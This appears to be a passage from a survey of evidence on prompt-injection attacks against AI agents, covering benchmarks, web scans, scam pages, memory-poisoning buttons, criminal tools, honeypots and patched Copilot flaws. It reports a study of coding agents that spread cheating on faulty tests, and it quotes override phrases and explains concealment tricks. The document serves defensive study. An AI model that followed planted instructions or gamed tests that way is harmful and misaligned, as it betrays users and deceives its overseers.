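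Participants in the Gray Swan competition saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to guess or discover much of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often such attacks happen. The bound is reasonable given what participants knew, but it doesn't account for persistence, because successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts with no sign of levelling off, and participants couldn't continue the exchange after the agent's first response.

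Some of the attacks would be easy to reuse. The researchers ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from a single participant, covered 21 scenarios and nine models. A method that works this widely could become an attack pattern if criminals adopted it, although many attacks did not work reliably even when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

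### Results on newer models

Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the old attacks work less well on some of the replacements. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a well-known attack against two current models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and it never succeeded.

That zero comes from 20 trials per condition. An attack that works 10% of the time would still fail all 20 trials in about one of every eight tests. The models also made some tool calls that served the attacker. When the researcher added a gateway that checks every tool call, it blocked seven such calls, including payments and two password changes.

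A different attack on the same benchmark succeeded far more often. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) describes injections aimed at the planning phase of agents built on GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku and Grok-4. They succeeded 47% of the time on the first two models combined and 77% of the time on Grok-4, so an agent's resistance to last year's attack texts is poor evidence that it will resist new ones. The paper's enforcement mechanism reduced the rate for the first two models to 2.5%.

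Larger tests also find wide differences. *AgentCanary* (2026) used a few standard injection templates, and the same template succeeded anywhere from about 2% to 98% of the time depending on the target. *INFUSE* (2026) covers 19 models, 40 long tasks and 41,824 attack runs. A substantial fraction of the attacks changed what the agent did, and the agents rarely refused explicitly, so a user might have seen nothing wrong. Greater capability alone did not make a model more robust. Dziemian and colleagues had likewise found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between capability and resistance, and thought the developer's training methods mattered more.

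*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, uses business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in finding such attacks, but if its claim is right, other testers' standard attacks were failing against that model, which would be real progress.

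Rankings of models can mislead, partly because an automated attacker may be better at attacking some models than others. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent runs and had its automated attacker, Shade, insert an injection in each. The report advises caution in comparing models because Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, and because a model can behave oddly in a replayed run that it did not produce. A large collection of successful attacks can also mislead. According to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), thousands of successes may be one attack repeated, and training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

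Researchers have begun to design tests that address these problems. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method, drawn from a study of 14 models, in which the attacks adapt to the target and the tester isolates one variable at a time. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models on AgentDojo with two attack surfaces to see whether a comparison made on one holds on the other.

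### Weaknesses in the software around the model

An agent can also fail because of the software that connects the model to its tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-source agents in May 2026: OpenClaw, IronClaw (a rewrite with more attention to security), Nanobot (a deliberately small program) and NemoClaw (Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to the machine).

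The researchers tried 16 attacks. In 11, the attacker could send the agent messages, and in the other five, the attacker supplied a malicious skill that the agent had installed. The attacker knew the source code and default settings but had no direct access to the machine. The researchers restored the machine to a clean state before each run and used a monitor in the operating system to see what the agent did instead of relying on its replies. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in up to three trials.

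None of the four agents resisted every attack. The table gives successful attacks out of those that applied to each agent.

| What the attack tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tool calls and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Protection of the agent's files, settings and credentials | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
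| Limits on whom and what the agent can contact | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs and security audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| **All attacks** | **16 of 16** | **7 of 12** | **7 of 15** | **11 of 16** |

Two attacks worked on all four agents. One extracted data from another user's session, and the other sent messages to people the agent should not have contacted. Sandboxing made the clearest difference, stopping most attempts to reach the agent's files and credentials. It did much less to protect one user's data from another user, because every agent combined trusted and untrusted material in the text it gave the model. IronClaw's low count is partly due to its smaller set of features, since four of the attacks targeted features it lacks.

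The "once in three" rule favours the attacker, but it suits a study of whether a protection exists at all. Pirch and colleagues used default settings, so a careful administrator might do better, and they ran the main tests with one open model. When they repeated the attacks on IronClaw with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5, most still worked, some after rewording. The theft of another user's data failed on GPT-5.5 within the budget they allowed. These results support their view that the weaknesses lie mainly in the agents' design, and they propose defences borrowed from operating systems.

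Many of the 16 attacks exploit old flaws, such as an unprotected log file, that attackers can reach through a model. The attack on memory is the clearest agent-specific case. A malicious skill could write to the memory of three of the four agents, and the fourth had no comparable feature to test.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It built the same investment assistant on two popular agent frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. In each version, a coordinating agent passed requests to one agent that read financial news and another that managed customers' shares. Unit 42 then ran nine attack scenarios on both versions.

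In three of Unit 42's nine scenarios, an ordinary user got the assistant to reveal which agents it contained, what their instructions were and how their tools worked. In five others, the attacker gained access to an internal network, files the code-running tool could reach, a cloud access token, a database table and another customer's records. In the ninth, a malicious web page caused the assistant to leak the conversation. Most of the attacks did not depend on the framework. Unit 42 traced them to insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools, and found that loosely written instructions could let an attacker succeed without prompt injection.

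The database attack and the access to another customer's records exploit ordinary web flaws. Extracting the specialist agents' instructions is closer to an agent-specific attack, because the attacker could talk only to the coordinator and relied on it to pass the request along. The scenarios show that these attacks are possible but don't measure how often they work. Every attack began in a new session with no earlier history, so the experiment didn't test memory poisoning.

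### What reproducible studies leave untested

To examine what experiments as a whole have covered, Baek and colleagues selected 22 studies from the literature behind their taxonomy. Each study carried out at least one concrete attack on an agent and released code, data or other materials.

Attacks that a bare model could not suffer are well represented among these studies. MCPTox tested hostile tool descriptions with 1,348 malicious cases based on 45 live MCP servers. AgentLAB has 644 cases of attacks that unfold over long interactions. In its memory tests, the attacker plants false content that the agent retrieves in a later task. Both studies demonstrate these attacks in a form that others can check.

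The coverage is uneven, though. Sixteen of the 22 studies tested single agents, and only seven tested a defence. Ten of the 11 benchmarks that Baek and colleagues examined also tested single agents. Researchers gave less attention to compromise that lasts from one session to another, attacks that wear down or deceive the human supervisor, and attacks on shared infrastructure or on tools that change after installation. Some studies also assume a strong attacker. Five, including AgentPoison, the best-known study of memory poisoning, are labelled "white-box", which means the attacker can inspect the inside of the system.

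Baek and colleagues warn that these gaps apply to their sample of studies, which excludes any that released no materials. The gaps still matter because slow attacks and attacks spread across several systems were tested less, and these include the attacks that most clearly depend on agents.

The 22 studies also define success differently. Baek and colleagues propose three levels. In model compromise, hostile content changes what the model writes. In agent compromise, it changes the agent's goal, plan, stored information or choice of action. System impact requires a verified change in the outside world, such as a completed payment. A 60% rate at the first level could be less serious than a 5% rate at the third, but studies may report both as "attack success".

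### Spread between agents

Six of the 22 studies used groups of agents in which the attacker was either one of the agents or positioned between them. In AiTM, an attacker intercepted messages between agents and made the group change its answers to multiple-choice questions. In MAMA, one agent tried to extract made-up personal data that only another agent held. Agents arranged in a chain were especially vulnerable to interception in AiTM, but chains were among the arrangements that generally leaked less in MAMA, so no arrangement is safest against every attack. Baek and colleagues do not regard these results as contradictory, because the attackers had different powers and aims.

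Behaviour can also spread without an attacker. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied cheating in groups of agents that write code. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to satisfy the faulty test.

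Vaid ran 17 experiments, most of them on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each separate model session that submitted work as one agent. When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" in the shared record, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

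Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. When an AI reviewer caught nearly every cheat and marked it as rejected, 34% of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Early warnings from honest agents reduced the spread, but most agents still cheated if the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

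These experiments bear on what an attacker might achieve, but they are not evidence of attacks, because nobody in them was trying to subvert the agents. An example that the system appeared to approve was enough to influence Vaid's agents, without the hostile instructions that most security tests look for. If an attacker compromised one agent in a team, its bad work might therefore influence the others even though every message looked like ordinary code. The automatic check that labels work as accepted would also need protection, and removing the compromised agent might not be enough while its work stayed in the shared record.

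There are good reasons not to conclude more than that. The cheat helped the agents pass a test that they could not pass honestly, whereas what an attacker wants, such as a copy of the customer list, usually does nothing for the agent's task. Agents also copied cheats written by other agents much more often (48 of 84 cases) than cheats written by the experimenters (11 of 84). They might copy an example planted by an outsider even less often.

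The behaviour also did not always last. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. These results only weakly support the idea that such behaviour would persist through an agent's memory.

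The choice of model also mattered greatly. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

### From a success rate to an estimate of harm

A success rate shows that an attack is possible under certain conditions. It cannot show that anyone uses the attack, because the attempts in the denominator are the researchers' own. For an attack that relies on planted text, the expected number of successful attacks is roughly

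hostile items planted × average number of agent readings per item × success rate per reading

Experiments estimate only the last term. The first depends on whether attackers find the method worthwhile. Attackers only partly control the second because, as *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) points out, someone who plants an injection cannot control whether or when an agent reads it. An attacker would also have to spend time redesigning test cases written for one simulated office before they would work in a real one.

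An attack's success rate alone can be a poor guide to danger, because the number of incidents also depends on how often agents encounter the attack. An attack that works only 0.5% of the time would cause about 5,000 incidents if agents read hostile pages a million times, more than an attack that works half the time but that nobody tries.

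## What observation of the web and live traffic shows

To find out how much hostile text attackers have planted, researchers have searched archives of the public web, security companies have examined pages and messages that pass through their products, and a few groups have set up decoys and waited for visitors. They have found thousands of prompt injections on web pages, but site owners wrote most of them, and very few would steal anything.

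### Google's search of the public web

In April 2026, Google reported a search for indirect prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. The main difficulty was false alarms, because most pages that contain a phrase like "ignore previous instructions" are articles about prompt injection. To filter them out, Google first used software to find pages with common injection phrases, then used its Gemini model to classify the suspicious text by its purpose and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and finally had people review the results.

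Much of what remained was fairly harmless. Some of it was pranks, such as invisible text meant to change an assistant's tone of voice. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business, and one elaborate attempt at this seems to have come from an automated marketing suite. Still others wanted to keep AI agents away, and one tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading, presumably to waste their time and computing power.

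Google classed two kinds of injection as malicious. A small number were designed to steal data, though the example Google published was a site author's experiment. Others told an assistant to delete all the files on the user's machine, which Google thought was unlikely to work. Google did not find significant numbers of the more advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025, and it concluded that attackers were not yet using that research at scale.

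Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It interprets this as growing interest among attackers. The increase is hard to assess because Google published the percentage without the counts. If the cases were independent, a rise from 50 to 66 could easily be chance, but a rise from 5,000 to 6,600 could not. The cases may not have been independent, since one site can put the same hidden text on thousands of pages.

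The archive is also incomplete. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that opt out of crawling, which excludes most social media. Google planned a separate study of injections on social media. The archive also doesn't contain private email or shared documents, where an agent like the invoice assistant gets most of its outside text.

### How common injections are

Google did not say what share of pages contained an injection. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) estimate this share in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. After grouping similar matches and checking them, they confirmed 12,075 (43%) as real injections. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines,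 for a total of 15,387.

Only the Common Crawl results can be turned into a rate. The researchers asked Censys and Shodan for pages that already matched a phrase, so those results have no meaningful denominator. For Common Crawl, the calculation is:

9,676 pages with an injection ÷ 1.2 billion pages ≈ 8 per million pages

285 hosts with an injection ÷ 24.8 million hosts ≈ 11 per million hosts

A host is roughly one website. The two rates measure different things, because a site owner can add an injection to thousands of pages by changing one setting, while a job site may carry injections from many unrelated employers.

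Site operators placed 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. They put more than half of these in HTTP headers, which contain technical information that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. Another 18% came from people who publish on someone else's platform, for instance by posting a job advertisement. Only 220 injections (2%) came from users' comments and similar contributions. These were on 127 pages, or about one page in ten million. Comments matter because they let attackers target the readers of a site they don't control, though attackers can also set up their own sites.

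Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of all cases. The most common template tells the model to return random numbers. Another, which would make a model repeat a fixed text indefinitely, appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts in the combined collection. It seems more likely that one configuration was copied to many of these hosts than that each operator separately decided to add the instruction.

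The table shows what the injections were for. Some had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers or endless text |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page or reuse personal details |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Any AI filling in this form must include a certain word |
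| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Recommend this product or cite this page |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | Reveal secrets or the developer's instructions |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive. Many of these cases may be defensive, because the main targets are programs that collect web content, often against the wishes of its publishers. The researchers describe the conflict between content owners and automated data collection as the central setting for these injections. Fewer than one injection in a thousand was meant to steal data.

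Of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. This probably overstates how long a typical injection lasts, because a snapshot is much more likely to include a page that stays up for a year than one that stays up for a day. A snapshot would easily miss short-lived fraud for the same reason.

### Whether models obey the injections

To see whether models follow text like this, Khodayari and colleagues selected 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs (1.6%).

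The page format made more difference than the size of the model. When the researchers reduced a page to plain text, models followed the injection 3.9% of the time, and small models did so 8% of the time. The rate fell to 1.1% when models received the page's HTML code or a structured snapshot of what a browser displays, and to 0.2% when they received the server's full response. This is probably because the page's structure contains clues that an instruction is hidden, while in plain text the instruction looks like any other sentence.

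Part of this drop comes from failed runs. Models gave no usable answer in 20% of the runs with HTML and 26% of those with the full response, because the pages were too long for some of them. Without the failed runs, the two rates rise to about 1.4% and 0.3%, still well below the rate for plain text. The snapshot is the fairest comparison, since only 3.5% of those runs failed. In six runs, a model identified the injection but followed it anyway.

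By these figures, an agent that opened pages from the archive at random would meet an injection about once in 124,000 pages. At a compliance rate of 1.6%, it would follow one about once in 8 million pages, and the most likely result would be nonsense in a summary. Agents don't choose pages at random, so their actual risk may differ. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, which lowers the risk, but a criminal can raise it by pushing a hostile page up the search results for something that agents often need. The test also covered only summaries, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent with tools would take a harmful action.

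### Why searching for known phrases misses new attacks

Both scans started from wording that was already known. Khodayari and colleagues took their phrases from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, then generated variants by swapping words, such as "commands" for "instructions". An injection with different wording never becomes a candidate, so later checks cannot find it.

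If only 10% of injections contain a listed phrase, the real rate would be about 80 pages per million instead of the 8 found. Nobody knows this share, and it must vary between kinds of attack. It will be high for pranksters who copy a phrase from an article and close to zero for attackers who invent something new. These searches are therefore most likely to miss the attacks that would show criminals have developed new methods.

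The choice of search phrases also affects the results. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's current task with another, which is unsurprising because so many of the search phrases tell a model to ignore its instructions. Google's finding that most injections were unsophisticated may partly have the same cause, since subtler ones would be less likely to contain a popular phrase.

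Some attackers already take precautions against such searches. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes a scam page that repeats its hidden message using look-alike letters from other alphabets, invisible characters, several languages, and sentences split across different parts of the page. A site can also show hostile text to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else, including the crawler that builds the archive. Khodayari and colleagues mention this problem, along with instructions inside images, and call their results a lower bound.

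A search could look for concealment or intent instead of phrases. Khodayari and colleagues considered using machine learning to detect injections but found it too expensive for more than a billion pages. Security companies face the same trade-off, although they can examine fewer pages more closely.

### Pages that try to defraud agents

The scam page that Unit 42 found advertises "military glasses" with a false discount and made-up comments. It contains 24 attempts to get an AI ad-review system to approve the page. Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and believes it was the first known case of malicious injection aimed at such a system. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad-review system in actual use.

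Unit 42 describes 12 cases. Some pages try to make an agent buy running shoes, take out a paid subscription or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Others try to make it delete a database, call a job candidate extremely qualified or print the word "cabbage" five million times. Because defenders rarely see whether an injection worked, Unit 42 rated severity by what its author seemed to want. A single hidden instruction to delete a database therefore counts as "critical", even if no agent that reads the page has access to one.

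Forcepoint, another security company, searched for four well-known phrases. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes the results as proof that attackers are actively using the technique as a weapon. Some of the ten pages look like attempts at fraud, including two that direct agents to payment links. Others may be innocent. One tells AI systems not to reveal "the flag", the term hacking competitions use for hidden text that players must find, so the page may belong to a puzzle. Another tells them to write a poem about corn. A third has a label in its code that includes the words "AI funnies". Sewani thinks the label is a disguise, but the site's owner may have been joking.

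*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026), by the security company Zscaler, provides the most convincing evidence of fraud. Zscaler found a website with fake documentation for a Python software library. The site's creator had filled it with search keywords so that an agent with a programming problem would be likely to find it. In hidden text and structured data, the creator claims that the agent must buy a $3 licence to fix an error, and supplies a payment link. Zscaler connected the site to ten GitHub repositories that lead to similar sites, including the running-shoe site that Unit 42 had described as a separate case. This connection suggests that somebody was running a campaign and not just testing an idea.

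To test the page, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, with no spending limit and no real money. The agent paid when it ran on 4 of the 26 models Zscaler tried. This shows that the page can work, but not that it has earned anything. The cryptocurrency wallet named on the page had received payments, but they were larger than the page asks for, so they may have come from earlier scams. The page also asks human developers to pay, so it is an ordinary scam that targets agents as well.

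Zscaler's other example was an imitation of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text labelling it as the official site. When the agent also had the real site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. One model accepted it when Zscaler supplied other web sources but left out the official address, and a different model accepted it when given only the fake site. Comparison with a trustworthy source was evidently a good defence in this case.

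Under the three-way test, nearly all of these are model attacks whose effects depend on the agent's tools. The fake documentation comes closest to being agent-specific, because it presents the payment as a step needed to finish the agent's job. But it is still delivered as hidden text that the model wrongly treats as reliable.

### Companies that plant text in assistants' memory

The best evidence of an agent-specific method in regular use comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to influence what assistants remember. Each button opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, it may favour the company in later conversations unrelated to the page.

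Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind among AI-related links in email traffic. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free button generators, which their makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

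This is memory poisoning, and it meets the earlier definition of an attack pattern because many companies use the same recognisable method. It counts as an attack even when the aim is only publicity, because the companies are trying to alter a user's stored data without informed consent. A criminal could use the same button to recommend a fraudulent investment site.

The request reaches the assistant as though the user had typed it, so a defence that treats text from web pages as untrusted might not stop it. The attack resembles cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious link makes a visitor's browser send a request in the visitor's name. The new part is that the effect persists in the assistant's memory.

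Microsoft counted attempts but did not count how many succeeded. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The count also has the usual weakness of a keyword search. The words Microsoft suggests looking for, such as "remember", "trusted" and "cite", would find these prompts but miss requests phrased differently. The published examples contain no instruction to ignore anything, so a search for override phrases would probably have missed all of them.

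The figures also changed in retelling. Microsoft reported about 50 prompts from 31 companies. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database with an AI-generated summary, puts the number of companies at more than 50.

### Injection tools for sale

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for injection tools that produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) dates the findings to July 2026.

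The calendar tool writes the hostile text into the agenda of a meeting invitation. Some calendar programs add invitations before the recipient accepts them, so an assistant that summarises the week's meetings would read the text even if its user had never opened the invitation. In Proofpoint's example, the text would make the assistant upload data to the attacker and then delete the prompt. Sellers also planned to put instructions in online advertisements, including in the image descriptions written for people who cannot see the images. An advertisement could carry hostile text onto a respectable site without its owner's knowledge.

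It is uncertain how well the tools work. One places an instruction inside a PDF file where, according to Proofpoint, an agent might not process it as the attacker intends. The company calls the methods experimental and says it has not seen hidden-text injection used regularly or on a large scale. Criminals sometimes sell one another tools that don't work, and an advertisement shows only that the seller expects customers, not that anyone has bought the tool or used it to steal.

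Proofpoint thinks most attackers still have little reason to change methods while deceiving people works so well. The company sells protection against indirect prompt injection, so it has a commercial reason to warn that this will change. The rest of its account is more credible because it says it hasn't seen widespread use of the technique.

### How to read security companies' counts

Security companies can see email, web traffic and customers' machines that independent researchers cannot. They also sell protection against what they find there. This affects which cases they publish and how they describe them, though it doesn't mean they invent cases. Their counts often lack a denominator, so we can't tell whether the problem is common.

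| Company | What it counted | Out of how many | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | 12 cases, plus percentages for a larger collection | Size of the collection not given | Web filtering and AI security |
| Sewani (Forcepoint) | 10 pages | Number of pages searched not given | Filtering that blocks such pages |
| Zscaler | 2 campaigns | Number of pages searched not given | A cloud security service |
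| Microsoft | 50 prompts from 31 companies | 60 days of links, number not given | Email security and an AI assistant |

Unit 42 reports that 28.6% of the injections it detected were meant to produce irrelevant output, but it does not give the underlying counts. The figure could mean 6 cases out of 21 or 6,000 out of 21,000. For injections meant to get past content moderation, the text gives 9.5% and the chart 5.5%, and a reader cannot tell which is right without the counts.

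Adding the companies' results together would not give a reliable total either, because their lists overlap. Unit 42 and Forcepoint both list the page that asks for $5,000, and Unit 42 and Zscaler both list the running-shoe site. A company's detections can also rise over time because it has improved its detector or gained customers, even if attackers' behavior has not changed.

A Forcepoint product page makes the finding sound stronger than it was by calling the ten injections "working attacks". Sewani's post explains how each one was meant to work but reports no test of whether any agent obeyed it.

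Sophos, by contrast, published a breakdown with a denominator. The company, which monitors customers' systems for intrusions, reviewed 38 cases that involved AI in some way. In 30 of them (79%), criminals had disguised malicious software as an AI product, usually by imitating the Claude brand. The victims thought they were installing a coding tool, so these were ordinary attacks on people. Where attackers used AI as a real capability, it assisted a human who remained in control. A headline reporting 38 "AI attacks" would have been accurate, but readers would have learned almost nothing from it about attacks on agents. Even this denominator is limited, because it covers only the AI-related cases and not all the intrusions that Sophos investigated.

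### Decoys that detect attacking agents

A honeypot is a decoy system that records what attackers do to it. Legitimate users have no reason to contact it, so almost any activity is suspicious. Two kinds are relevant to AI agents, and their results are easy to confuse. One is meant to detect agents that carry out attacks. The other poses as an agent, or as a server that supplies tools to agents, to find out who attacks such systems.

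Decoy servers meant to detect attacking AI agents look like ordinary vulnerable servers. Their operators hide instructions in the servers' responses that a language model might follow but a person or a simple script would not. They also measure response times, since a model usually reacts faster than a person. In an early trial of about three months, one such server recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight possible AI agents, about one per million attempts.

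Some website owners also use this method, which turns prompt injection into a defence. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 such injections on 18 hosts. These trap an agent by getting it to do something revealing, such as contacting an outside address.

A decoy counts only the attackers that fall for it. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) discusses a test by the company Horizon3.ai of whether AI models fall for the same lures as human hackers. The human testers fell for the lures about 37% of the time. If attacking agents respond differently, a decoy designed for people will give a poor estimate of how many there are.

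Much more data is needed on how AI attackers behave. In a report on detecting them for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) say this knowledge is "almost entirely lacking" and recommend that existing honeypot operators start collecting data on agents. That would help with attacks that use agents, but a company whose own agent has been hijacked would learn little from it.

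### Decoys that pose as agents or tool servers

The security company GreyNoise set up decoy MCP servers in 2025 to see whether attackers were looking for the connections between agents and their tools. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) describes three designs, one open to anybody, one that required a key, and one that imitated a developer's server with an exposed key. None recorded an attack designed for MCP. GreyNoise concluded that such servers were so far "being noticed, but not pursued".

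A later decoy attracted more attention. According to OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform*, an entry on a site that collects threat reports, researchers ran an MCP server without a password between May and July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it, 596 of them communicated in the MCP protocol, and 24 exploited it. The 24 ran 628 commands, read files 255 times and tried 248 times to look up stored secrets. Three stolen credentials were later used against a live Amazon cloud account, in two cases to run AI models at somebody else's expense.

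Activity on the decoy rose from 39 tool calls in May to 877 by mid-July. There were only 24 attackers, so one or two busy ones could account for much of the increase. Comparing this result with GreyNoise's is also risky, because the two groups used different decoys and attackers may have found one more tempting. Still, by the summer of 2026 some attackers knew how to use MCP once they had found an open server.

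Under the three-way test, this was an ordinary attack. The server let anyone run commands and read files, and the attackers used that access, much as attackers use a database exposed without a password. They didn't have to deceive a model, change a plan or exploit an agent's trust in a tool.

Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, from August 2026, reports similar activity on decoys that imitate AI infrastructure. Attackers probed Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine, to find copies that could be made to contact an outside address. This is a familiar weakness in web software. In another incident, an attacker broke into AI infrastructure, set up Strix, an autonomous agent for security testing, and used it to attack a third party.

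Some newer decoys could record more. The security-testing company Cobalt built one that imitates both an AI assistant and a company's internal MCP server. It captures messages, requests for resources and the results that tools send back, so it could reveal attempts to interfere with how an agent works, not only with the text its model receives. *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* proposes a simpler trap, a false entry in the list of tools on a developer's machine. An intruder may read the list and try the false server, which sets off an alarm. The trap gives few false alarms, but it detects intruders only after they have got in by another route.

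All of these decoys wait for an attacker to make contact, which seriously limits their use for studying attacks on agents. An attacker who uses indirect prompt injection plants text where the agent may read it, and never has to contact the agent. Security researchers faced the same problem when criminals began to attack web browsers through malicious pages. They responded with client honeypots, programs that visit pages and record which ones attack them.

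Zscaler's test agent worked much like this, although Zscaler chose the pages in advance. An agent meant to find unknown attacks would browse widely and receive email, with false credentials and a payment tool that moves no money. Its operators would look for unexpected actions instead of familiar phrases, so they could notice attacks with new wording. To catch memory poisoning, they would have to keep the same agent running for weeks and save every change to its memory.

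## What case reports show

A case report follows one flaw or event in detail, so it can show how an attack unfolded and sometimes what harm it did. The reports on AI agents describe three kinds of case: flaws that researchers found and reported to the vendor, attacks on users by real adversaries, and agents that got into systems they should not have entered, with no attacker directing them. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the academic literature on AI and agent security is extensive, while documented incidents in operation are relatively few. Many so-called incidents are flaws that researchers demonstrated.

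### Flaws that researchers found first

The best-known flaw in an AI agent is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Researchers at Aim Labs, a security company, found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's email and documents. An outsider only had to send an employee one crafted email. When Copilot later drew on that email, the instructions in it could make Copilot send internal data to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack chained several bypasses of Microsoft's defences, including one for its classifier of injected text and another for its removal of links.

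Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to Windows Central. In June, The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit. The term is accurate in that the product was in commercial use, but it was researchers who showed that the attack worked.

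The ShareLeak flaw (CVE-2026-21520) affected Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. Many of these agents process forms that outsiders fill in. CSO Online (2026) describes how an attacker could type instructions into a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that overrode the agent's purpose and made it send customer records to an outside server. Capsule Security, which found the flaw, reported a similar one in Salesforce's Agentforce. According to Claw Times (2026), Microsoft received the report on 24 November 2025 and released a patch on 15 January 2026, but Capsule found that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving. Salesforce said it had fixed the specific scenario, and it now requires a person to confirm an agent's email actions by default.

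STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives Microsoft's status for ShareLeak as "Not Exploited". It also includes a statistical forecast of a 1.4% probability of exploitation within 30 days.

Reprompt (CVE-2026-24307) began with a link to Microsoft's genuine website that opened Copilot Personal, the consumer version of the assistant, with a request already filled in. One click was enough, according to *Reprompt* (2026) by Varonis, the security company that discovered the flaw. The assistant then fetched further instructions from the attacker's server, which could base each question on the previous answer, and the exchange continued even after the user closed the chat. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) says the researchers obtained the target's name, location and details from past conversations. According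 to BeyondMachines, Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw on 31 August 2025, and the patch came on 13 January 2026. Varonis reports no criminal use of the flaw, but the "Summarize with AI" buttons described in the previous section also open an assistant with a prefilled request.

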